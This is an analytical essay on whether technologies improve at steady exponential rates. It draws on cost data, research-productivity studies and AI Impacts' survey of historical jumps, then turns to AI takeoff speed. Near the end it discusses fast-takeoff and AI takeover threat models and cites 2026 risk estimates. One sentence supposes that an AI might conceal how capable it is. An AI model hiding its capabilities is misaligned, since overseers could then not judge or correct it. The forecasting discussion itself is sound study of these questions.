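Forecasts of a product's cost ought to be better if they use how much of it the world will make, rather than only the date. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested this in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using 51 technologies, nearly all of them from Farmer and Lafond's 53. An experience curve plots cost against cumulative production, and under Wright's law it is a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. Lafond and colleagues estimated how much each year's change in cost depended on that year's growth in cumulative production.

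They also gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have. Even with this advantage, it did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Lafond and colleagues note that an earlier comparison, by Alberth in 2008, had found Wright's law far better. Their result agrees with the larger study of 62 technologies.

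Estimates by Lafond and his co-authors imply that each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost of transistors by 44%, solar modules by 23% and wind turbines by 5%. Some of their other estimates are much less meaningful. The figure for isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, is 69%, but it comes from nine years in which cumulative production grew by only about a fifth. At that pace a doubling would take 30 years, and the 
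data don't show what would happen to the cost over that long. Another problem is that the records leave out earlier production, so Lafond and his co-authors inferred it by assuming that production had always grown at its later average rate.

Cost is also only one measure of progress. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet et al., 2016) compared technical performance in 28 areas of technology with possible measures of effort, including patents. According to Lafond et al., the results showed that costs fell exponentially even in areas where the annual number of patents did not grow exponentially. This favours Moore's law over Wright's if patents are a fair measure of experience, which is doubtful because a company can make many more units, and learn from them, without patenting anything.

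### From near zero to the rates of computing

Exponential improvement can be very slow. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, write that technical performance usually improves exponentially, but at rates that vary greatly between areas of technology. The rates at which costs change vary just as much. The table converts some of Farmer and Lafond's average annual changes into percentages.

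| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | −36% | 1.5 years |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −30% | 1.9 years |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | −11% | 6 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
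| Polystyrene | 26 | −6% | 12 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | −4% | 17 years |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | −3% | 23 years |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | −2% | 35 years |
| Motor gasoline | 23 | about 0% | none |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1% | none |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | none |

The technologies in the first five rows, all in electronics or DNA sequencing, improved much faster than the others among the 53. The fastest of the rest was polyester fibre. At 39% a year, the cost of a transistor falls by more than 99% in ten years. The cost of polystyrene also falls exponentially, but at 6% a year it drops by a little under half in that time, which few people would call explosive.

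The prices of coal, oil and other raw materials mostly show no downward trend. According to Farmer and Lafond, the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, and coal now costs about what it did in 1890. They and other collaborators examined more than a hundred minerals, and the price of every one changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes such commodities from technologies.

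Many products combine the two, which can limit how far their cost falls. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity. If the price of coal stays flat, the total can't fall below that 40% without more efficient power stations, however cheap the stations become. A typical station already turns about a third of the coal's energy into electricity. Raising that to two thirds would halve the fuel needed per unit of electricity, while the cost of solar modules has been halving about every seven years.

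All these figures come from technologies that someone has measured for years. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to estimate improvement rates for the rest from patents. They divided US patents into 1,757 areas, each made up of inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific principles. They then predicted each area's improvement rate from the average centrality of its patents, a measure of how important they are in the network of patent citations.

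MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that the predicted improvement rates in the published version range from 2% a year, for hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216% a year, for a class of systems that exchange information. The earlier preprint gave a range of 1.9% to 228.8%. More than 80% of the areas improve by less than 25% a year, and those predicted to improve faster than computer chips rely mainly on software and algorithms. The number of patents in an area was a poor predictor of its improvement rate.

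This is by far the broadest survey, but it can't show that technologies improve exponentially. The team had measured rates for only 30 areas, which contain less than 15% of US patents, and used them to calibrate the method. For the other areas, the method assumes a single yearly rate and predicts it. MIT News quotes Singh as saying that in some large fields, including software and clinical medicine, people have rarely if ever made the long-term measurements needed to estimate a rate directly. The fastest predicted rates are in one of these fields, so they are especially hard to check.

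### Trends that accelerated and trends that stopped

Computing has the longest run of rapid improvement, but its growth rate has not been constant over long periods. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six historical series and argued that progress was super-exponential. Farmer and Lafond cite this study and the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) in concluding that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

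A growth rate that rose over a century may have risen continuously, or it may have jumped once or twice, for example when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. If a quantity grows by 2% a year for 50 years and then by 40% a year for another 50, each half is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but a curve that steepens throughout would fit the whole century much better than one straight line. Continuous acceleration gives some reason to expect further acceleration, whereas a single jump in the past gives little.

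Either way, the computing record is evidence against part of the steady-trend argument. The first premise, that improvement rates have been roughly constant for decades, can still be true, because 50 years is several decades. But the second premise is that those rates held through changes of technical method, and in computing, the field closest to AI, the rate seems to have risen while the methods changed completely.

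Other trends have stopped, such as the growth in aircraft speed. In 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official record, at 41 kilometres an hour. In 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, an American reconnaissance jet, reached 3,530. Between those dates the record grew by an average of 6.6% a year, doubling about every 11 years. No crewed jet has officially flown faster since. If the earlier rate had continued, the record would now be about 85,000 kilometres an hour, roughly twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. Passenger jets cruise at about the same speed as they did around 1960, and Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, left service in 2003.

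Those 70 years of airspeed growth are longer than all but one of the records in Farmer and Lafond's list, yet an analyst who extended the trend in 1976 would have been badly wrong. Physics was a better guide than the past trend, because drag and heating become severe well above the speed of sound.

Sometimes only one measure of a technology stalls. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) points out that the clock frequency of microprocessors, the number of cycles a chip runs each second, stopped following its trend while other measures of chips continued to improve. Someone who measured computing by clock frequency instead of the number of transistors would therefore have reported the end of exponential progress.

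Berleant and colleagues studied how long spacecraft sent to explore the Moon, planets and other bodies keep working, and this trend is harder to interpret. An exponential fitted to the whole record doubles every 7 years, but most of the improvement came before the 1990s, and for NASA-led missions since then the doubling time is 17 years. They suggest that progress may have stalled, or that newcomers with short-lived craft brought the average down.

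The early growth may also be partly an artefact of plotting each craft by the year it stopped working, a choice made because many recent ones, including the two Voyager probes launched in 1977, were still running. The first craft in the data flew in 1959, so one that stopped in 1965 could have lasted at most about six years, however well built, while one that stopped in 1990 could have lasted 31. The longest possible lifespan therefore rises with the stopping year, and some upward trend would appear even if spacecraft had never improved.

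### How the samples were chosen

The three cost studies use largely the same database, so their agreement mostly shows that different statistical methods give similar results on the same technologies. A mistake in the data, or a bias in which technologies the database includes, would affect all three.

Nagy and his co-authors included every technology for which they could find cost and production figures for at least ten consecutive years, measured in the same unit throughout. These requirements exclude any product that failed within a decade, and any that changed so much that its old unit no longer made sense. Lafond and his co-authors add that the database comes from experience curves in the published literature and is not a representative sample. People are more likely to publish an experience curve for a product that is getting cheaper, because there is little to plot otherwise.

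The sample is also mostly chemicals, plastics and metals, which make up about three quarters of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end no later than that. Factories making these products faced the same energy prices and postwar boom, so their costs could have fallen together for reasons that had little to do with each product. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis after removing about half of the technologies at random, and the growth of the errors barely changed. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a small group of technologies, but removing series at random can't correct a bias that most of them share.

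Even in this favourable sample, Farmer and Lafond dropped one technology in five because it showed no significant improvement. Some of these had only nine or ten years of data and may have been improving too slowly for the test to detect, but others clearly weren't getting cheaper. The share without steady improvement would presumably be larger in a fair sample of everything inventors have attempted, but nobody has such a sample.

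Among products that people kept making and measuring for a decade or more, costs usually fell at a roughly steady percentage rate, which rarely exceeded 10% a year outside electronics and DNA sequencing. This evidence doesn't show that most technologies improve exponentially, but it may be enough for the steady-trend argument, which only requires exponential improvement to persist once it has begun. AI has already been improving for years.

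Selection also affects the evidence on persistence. Farmer and Lafond judged improvement over each complete record, so they would probably have excluded a product whose cost fell for ten years and then climbed back. Forecasts for such products go most wrong, so the measured errors are probably somewhat too small.

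## What produces exponential progress and what it costs

Whether a steady percentage fall in cost will continue depends on what causes it. Researchers have proposed that manufacturers learn by producing, that engineers find better components by trial and error, that inventors combine old ideas into new ones, and that new methods replace those that have reached their limits. Most of these explanations work only if something else, such as production or research, grows exponentially.

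### Learning by producing

Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production and doesn't mention time. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that it nevertheless implies an exponential fall over time if cumulative production grows exponentially:

Wright's law: *C* = *C*₀ × *X*⁻ʷ

Exponential production: *X* = *X*₀ × eʳᵗ

Combined: *C* = *C*₀ × *X*₀⁻ʷ × e⁻ʷʳᵗ

Here *C* is unit cost, *X* is cumulative production, *w* measures how strongly cost responds to production, and *r* is the yearly increase in the logarithm of *X*. The logarithm of cost therefore falls by *w* × *r* every year.

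Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Then 2⁻ʷ = 0.8, so *w* = 0.322. If production has long been growing by 30% a year, cumulative production grows at the same rate, and *r* = log 1.3 = 0.262. Multiplying *w* by *r* gives 0.084, so cost falls by about 8% a year.

Real figures often fit this relation closely. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated *w* at 0.380 and *r* at 0.318. The product is 0.121, which equals the average yearly fall in the logarithm of the price. But this match is weak evidence that production causes the fall. When production grows smoothly, the usual estimate of *w* nearly equals the cost trend divided by the production trend, so multiplying it by the production trend gives back the cost trend. The match is worse where production grew erratically. For wind turbines, the product is 0.025, while the actual fall was 0.038.

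Cumulative production is usually smooth because it is a running total, which one bad year hardly changes. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 26 percentage points for production but only 4 for cumulative production. This smoothness is why Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law give such similar forecasts, and why past data rarely show which is right. Falling costs may also increase production, rather than the reverse. If costs fell exponentially for reasons unrelated to production and buyers responded by buying more, cost and cumulative production would still follow Wright's law.

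The two laws' predictions differ most when production stops growing. In the next table, cost starts at 100 and falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Production grows by 30% a year in one column and stays constant in the other.

| Years | Production grows 30% a year | Production stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 66 | 74 |
| 10 | 43 | 64 |
| 20 | 18 | 53 |
| 40 | 3 | 44 |

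If learning by producing causes the fall in cost, an exponential trend fades when the market fills up, even if the product is nowhere near a physical limit. With flat production, cost takes 40 years to fall about as far as it would otherwise have fallen in ten. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost would keep falling by 8% a year.

### Searching for better components

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers an explanation of Wright's law by deriving a similar law from trial and error. In the simplest case, which John Muth had studied earlier, a technology has one component whose cost lies between 0 and 1. Each attempt at innovation draws a new cost at random from that range, and engineers keep it if it is lower than the current one. Half of all attempts succeed when the current cost is 0.5, but only one in a hundred succeeds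 when it is 0.01. A success halves the cost on average, whatever the current cost, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. After *n* attempts the average cost is 1 / (1 + *n*), so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before.

Most technologies have many components, and changing one often affects others. McNerney and his co-authors therefore let each component affect *d* components, including itself. An attempt draws new costs for the whole group, and the engineers accept the change only if the group's total cost falls. After many attempts:

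cost ∝ *n*^(−1/(*γd*))

*γ* stands for how hard it is to improve a single component. If *γd* is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If *γd* is 3, the same doubling cuts the cost by 21%, close to the 20% that McNerney and colleagues give as typical for real products. Halving the cost then takes eight times as many attempts in total, and cutting it by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many. This long-run rate depends on the number of connections between components, not on the number of components.

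In real designs, some components have more connections than others, which creates bottlenecks. Engineers can improve a component by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it. The easiest route is the one that affects the fewest other components. The component that is hardest to improve, even by its easiest route, sets the long-run pace for the whole technology. Total cost falls fairly steadily if several components tie as the hardest to improve, but if there is only one, cost may stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly.

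In the formula, cost depends on the number of attempts, not on time, so it falls exponentially over time only if the number of attempts grows exponentially. With a constant number of attempts a year, cost would fall ever more slowly, as in the flat-production column above. The formula lets cost keep falling toward zero, but in practice the cost of materials and fuel prevents this.

Testing the model is difficult because nobody records attempts at innovation. Analysts use substitutes such as cumulative production, research spending or time, and they disagree about which is best. McNerney and his co-authors also acknowledge that a designer who knows some science should do better than random draws, and that engineers can redesign a product to have fewer connections. The model still makes one testable prediction, that technologies with more connections should improve more slowly. *Artifact interactions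 retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) tested this with patent data, and the results supported it.

### Combining old ideas

In their earlier work on design theory, Basnet and Magee explain exponential growth by how inventors combine ideas. They simulate a pool of ideas shared by inventors in every field. At each step the inventors pair up all the ideas, and each pair has a 25% chance of producing a new one. A pool of 100 ideas forms 50 pairs and gains about 12 ideas, while a pool of 1,000 gains about 125, so the pool grows by about 12.5% a step whatever its size.

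This growth could continue forever if inventors could combine the same ideas repeatedly. Basnet and Magee consider that unrealistic, so in a second version of their model each basic idea can appear only once in any combination. A basic idea is one that first puts a natural effect to use, such as sending light along a fibre by reflecting it off the inside walls. With *n* basic ideas, the pool cannot exceed 2ⁿ − 1 ideas, which is 1,023 for ten basic ideas and 1,048,575 for twenty. The pool therefore follows an S-curve, levelling off as the combinations run out.

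Each extra basic idea roughly doubles the limit. The pool takes about six steps to double, so it can keep growing at nearly the full rate if a new basic idea arrives at least once in that time. In the full simulation, these ideas come from science, which depends on technology for better instruments. Runs that began with twenty basic ideas grew at close to the full rate throughout. The slowest of those that began with five repeatedly stalled and averaged a third of that rate.

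If all technologies draw on the same pool, why do some improve so much faster than others? Basnet and Magee propose:

improvement rate = growth rate of the pool × *A* / *d*

As before, *d* is the number of components that each change affects. *A* measures how strongly performance depends on the dimension that designers change. Making a chip's features 10% smaller lets it do over a third more computing per unit of volume. Making a combustion engine 10% larger raises its power per unit of volume by at most 10%. *A* is therefore at least three times as large for chips as for engines, and chips have improved about seven times as fast. Basnet and Magee admit that two technologies are too few for a proper test.

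The model also assumes that the number of attempts grows as fast as the pool of ideas, because every idea takes part in an attempt at every step. If we ignore the limit on combinations, a pool of ten ideas grows to about 1,100 after 40 steps. If inventors could make only five attempts a step, as they did at the start, the pool would grow linearly and reach 60. Basnet and Magee recognise that the exponential depends on this assumption, and defend it by pointing out that patents, research spending and the number of graduate engineers have all grown roughly exponentially.

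### One method after another

Technologies often improve through a succession of methods, each with its own S-curve. In computing, electromechanical relays replaced gears, vacuum tubes replaced relays, and transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The long-run trend can therefore continue smoothly even though each method levels off.

For the long-run trend to be exponential, however, new methods must arrive in a regular pattern. If each one multiplies performance by ten before it levels off, and a new one arrives every ten years, performance grows by an average of 26% a year. If they arrive every twenty years, the average is 12%. If each method instead adds the same absolute amount, long-run growth is linear. So a succession of S-curves can explain how a trend outlives any one method, but not why its percentage rate stays constant. Something else must keep the size and timing of the jumps regular.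 In Basnet and Magee's simulation, this is the steady supply of basic ideas from science.

Such a trend ends when a method reaches its limit before a successor is ready, and past growth may give little warning of this. In one of Basnet and Magee's runs, which began with ten basic ideas, growth was smooth for a long time and then stalled because the next basic idea had not arrived.

### How much research the trends required

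Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure how much research it took to sustain several trends. They start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" generally estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries don't count as more research. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by this number. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity halves.

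The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year, doubling every two years. The number of researchers needed to sustain that rate grew by about 7% a year, or a factor of 18 over the period, so research productivity fell by the same factor.

They report the same pattern elsewhere. Crop yields kept rising, but research on crops increased so much that its productivity fell. In medicine, they measured progress by the years of life gained from lower death rates, and found that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 1.2 to 25.3 for heart disease and various cancers. It also fell sharply in their data on individual firms, where they used growth in sales and employment as rough measures of what research had achieved. For the United States as a whole, they estimate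 that research effort must double every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

### The dispute over research productivity

These results depend on what counts as one unit of progress, as Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show with chip data in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. For the same curve of transistor counts, research productivity fell by a factor of 18 if each idea raises the count by a fixed percentage, but rose by a factor of about 64,000 if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. It rose in the second case because the yearly increase in transistors was more than a million times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of Bloom et al.'s study, also questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

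Bloom and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They call the percentage definition "just a convenient definition" and suggest that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" This seems a good answer for chips. It makes the study less informative about whether good ideas are running out, but the narrower question matters here because the steady-trend argument is about percentage growth.

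The answer works less well for medicine, where Bloom and colleagues switched to counting years of life because, they explain, life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady amount rather than a steady percentage. Guzey and his co-authors reply that the amount wasn't very steady, since life expectancy rose by 0.38 years annually between 1900 and 1949 and by 0.18 between 1950 and 2010. They also calculate that research productivity between 1975 and 2006 would have fallen by a factor of 1.9 under the percentage definition, and risen by a factor of 1.2 under a definition in which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last. The yields of all the crops in the study also grew linearly, but Bloom and colleagues kept the percentage definition for them.

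Guzey and colleagues argue that switching between absolute and percentage measures makes a finding of falling research productivity almost automatic. A researcher who chooses absolute amounts after seeing linear progress, or percentages after seeing exponential progress, will find constant output either way. Research productivity must then fall whenever the number of researchers rises, however fast progress is. This is a serious problem for the claim that ideas are getting harder to find in every field. It doesn't change the fact that percentage growth in chips was steady while effort rose 18-fold, though Guzey and colleagues also dispute how robust the chip results are.

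Individual fields may also be a poor guide to technology as a whole. Research on vacuum tubes could have become less productive just as transistors were opening up a new field. Bloom said in an interview that progress in any one area obviously slows, and that the question is whether enough new areas appear to make up for it. He and his co-authors address this with data on total factor productivity, the part of the whole economy's output that labour and capital do not explain. Guzey and colleagues consider this a terrible measure of innovation and add that its growth in the United States has not been exponential. Total factor productivity covers the whole economy, as Bloom's question requires, but it measures progress much less directly than a count of transistors does.

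### If effort stopped growing

Steady exponential progress in chips came with exponentially growing research effort, and the growth of patents and research spending suggests that the same is true of technology more widely. But this doesn't show how much of the progress the extra effort caused. The number of researchers kept rising while transistor counts kept doubling, so we have no period in which to see what happens when research stops growing.

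Two assumptions fit the record equally well. The first is that progress is proportional to research effort and becomes harder as chips improve. Between 1971 and 2014 the transistor count doubled about 21 times while the effort needed rose 18-fold, so each doubling made the next about 14% harder. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the count would have doubled only about ten times by 2014, and the doubling time would have risen from two years to nearly eight. The second is that the extra researchers made no difference, perhaps because they duplicated each other's work or because the important advances came from other fields, so the count would have doubled 21 times without them.

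The second assumption may be partly true of individual fields, though it seems extreme. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* found no support for the idea that technologies improve faster when people put more effort into them. One explanation is that each field relies more on discoveries made elsewhere than on its own work. Another is that the study measured effort badly. If the first explanation is right, a field that froze its own research might lose little as long as research elsewhere kept growing, but a worldwide freeze could still slow every field.

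The two assumptions also lead to different predictions if research effort begins to grow with the technology, as it might if better chips could do more of the research. If effort doubled whenever the transistor count did, it would at first double every two years instead of about every ten. Under the first assumption, effort would then grow much faster than difficulty, and the percentage rate of progress would rise. Under the second, the rate would stay at 35% a year.

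## How often technologies jump ahead of their trends

AI that does research could steepen the trend in AI progress, but AI might also leap ahead of its trend in a single step. A fast takeoff could start this way, with one new method delivering at once the progress that researchers had expected to take decades. The record of such leaps in other technologies is evidence about AI. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, spent several years collecting cases. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs.

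### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a sudden advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers measured one. For each new record, they estimated the trend up to the previous record, nearly always as a straight line or an exponential. They calculated how many years the trend would have taken to get from the previous record to the new one, then subtracted the years it actually took. Suppose the last record was 600 units, the trend was 2 units a year, and a new record of 800 came five years later. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years on the trend, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

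*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa 2020) gives a real example. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span of any suspension bridge grew from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, which put it about 130 years ahead of that linear trend. But an exponential through the same two records grows by 1.1% a year, and the bridge is only a little over 50 years ahead of it.

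AI Impacts counted jumps that put a technology at least 10 years ahead of its trend, and called jumps of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real surprise.

### What AI Impacts found

The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of 10 years or more, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons, and a ceramic superconductor found in 1987.

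*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) finds at least one large, robust jump in 12 of 38 trends. It calculates that each trend had, on average, a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year, yet these jumps accounted for 14% of the average trend's total progress.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress. It gathered them by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound, though it may have missed some jumps in trends it followed only briefly.

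Even in this sample, several famous advances produced no jump. Penicillin caused no jump ahead of the trend in American deaths from syphilis. The best chess programs never got ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, did not produce a jump either, although the trend before it was only two years long.

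Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link is automatic, because when progress speeds up, the first new records will lie above the old trend. Still, the link is further evidence against the claim that growth rates stay the same when methods change.

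### Bombs, aeroplanes and an enormous ship

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend. It attributes the jump's size to nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones.

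The cost of explosive power shows no such jump. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development. In 1920, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, and the same explosive power from ammonium nitrate cost $5,600. The comparison is rough because the conventional prices cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements there. Grace's figures fit this. Trends in secondary features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends.

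Some jumps happen when gradual progress crosses a threshold. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Aeroplane speeds were rising faster than ship speeds, but no aeroplane could fly the 1,600 miles or so without stopping. The first to do so, a modified bomber, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts that flight 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military payload could cross. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, at 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead if it had had the range. Sixteen years of progress in aircraft speed therefore showed up in the Atlantic record all at once, when aeroplanes became able to fly that far.

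A jump of this kind was close to unavoidable with missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace argues that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

How far the Great Eastern, launched in 1858, jumped ahead of its trend depends on the curve assumed. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships. But those ships had been growing more like a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Ship sizes then stopped following the hyperbola, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

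### A list that nobody chose for its jumps

To estimate how common jumps are, we need a sample of technologies that weren't chosen for being abrupt. Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, took 50 from Wikipedia's history of technology. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big" (24% of the 50 technologies), including powered flight and radar.

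Sempere guessed that closer study would find a third of the big jumps to be large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. Among technologies that had a big jump, the first came after an average of 88 years, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. He converted this to a chance of about 1% a year. Multiplying that by the 10% gives a randomly chosen technology about a 0.1% chance each year of a large, robust jump.

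Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his measurements are much looser. He relied on his own judgement instead of data, and suspects that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. A commenter from AI Impacts provided a partial check: the group had already studied seven of the 12 technologies that Sempere considered likely to have had big jumps, and had found large, robust jumps in three. If the same share held for all 12, about 5 of the 50 technologies in his sample would have had such jumps, which is close to his estimate. But seven cases are very few, and Wikipedia's editors may favour technologies that arrived dramatically.

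For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, and about 2% a year if AI is a technology that has such a jump. He says he did not make this adjustment in a principled way. He also notes that his rates may apply only while people do the research, which would stop being the case if the feedback argument is right.

### Do slightly worse versions come first?

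Robin Hanson made an early case against a sudden break in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. Many people would improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention would help others make the next. On this view, the AI revolution, like industrialisation, would have no single identifiable moment when it happened.

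In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added his own. He argued that if people can build something impressive now, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. A slightly worse version of a transformative technology is still very useful, so someone will usually have built it. A technology should therefore rarely transform the world before a weaker version has had noticeable effects. For this reason, he expected world output to double over four years before it doubled in one. If he is right, governments and researchers will get a warning, and can test AI that is slightly less capable than people before anyone builds AI that is far more capable.

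Yudkowsky replies that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once someone has found the right thing to plot, even if it didn't look smooth to the people living through it. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Weaker versions may also have little visible effect because regulators keep them off the market, or because an AI conceals how capable it is.

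He also thinks that AI progress itself will be abrupt, and cites the atomic bomb and the step from chimpanzees to humans. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) explains that his nuclear analogy refers to how quickly a pile of nuclear fuel goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material, rather than to the jump in explosive power. The reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly fewer than one new neutron, and grows if each produces slightly more than one. But crossing that threshold doesn't by itself make growth fast, as the slow doubling of the 1942 Chicago reactor shows.

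The historical cases support parts of both positions. Aeroplanes had flown for 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic non-stop, so slightly worse versions came first, as Christiano would expect. But the effect on Atlantic travel was abrupt, which fits Yudkowsky's view. Nuclear weapons are harder for Christiano to explain, since no bomb of intermediate power came first. Their cost per ton of TNT equivalent didn't jump, but this does little to support his view, because the important change in 1945 was that one aeroplane could destroy a city.

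Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight is less convincing as a criticism of AI Impacts' data, because the researchers chose measures that seemed likely to show jumps. It is more convincing as a warning to forecasters, who must decide in advance which measure matters. A commenter on Sempere's post asks whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs.

### Continuous growth can be fast

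AI Impacts considers a large jump on the way to human-level AI unlikely by default. It finds the arguments that AI differs from other technologies uncompelling, "but not decisively so". This view is a reason to doubt that one group will suddenly pull far ahead, but it is only weak evidence about how long takeoff will take.

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, so an enormous jump looks small in a field that is already moving fast. If developers crossed Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in effective compute overnight, they would be four years ahead of a trend that grows tenfold a year, which is too little for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. Another commenter on Sempere's post similarly calculates that, when large AI projects cost about $100 million, a secret project costing $1 trillion would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computing power.

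Takeoff could also be fast without any jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Davidson's simulation assumes gradual progress, yet takeoff lasts less than a year in some runs.

A large jump does not always lead to further rapid growth. Egyptian builders went from the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser to a 146.5-metre pyramid in about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

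### Christiano's forecast in 2026

Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be slow, and used to put the chance of a fast one at about one in three. By November 2026 he was much more worried about the near future. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and put the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity within the year closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself.

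In a lecture series that month, Christiano (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026) said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, with much of that risk after the first year. He added that any probability is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or reference class can supply one. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that most people who worry about such extreme risks think they are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

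Christiano says his most obvious mistake was about speed, and that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated" (quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). He mentions two recent developments that changed his mind: how well AI now performs on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and a report by the research organisation METR, which found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving at about twice their earlier rate.

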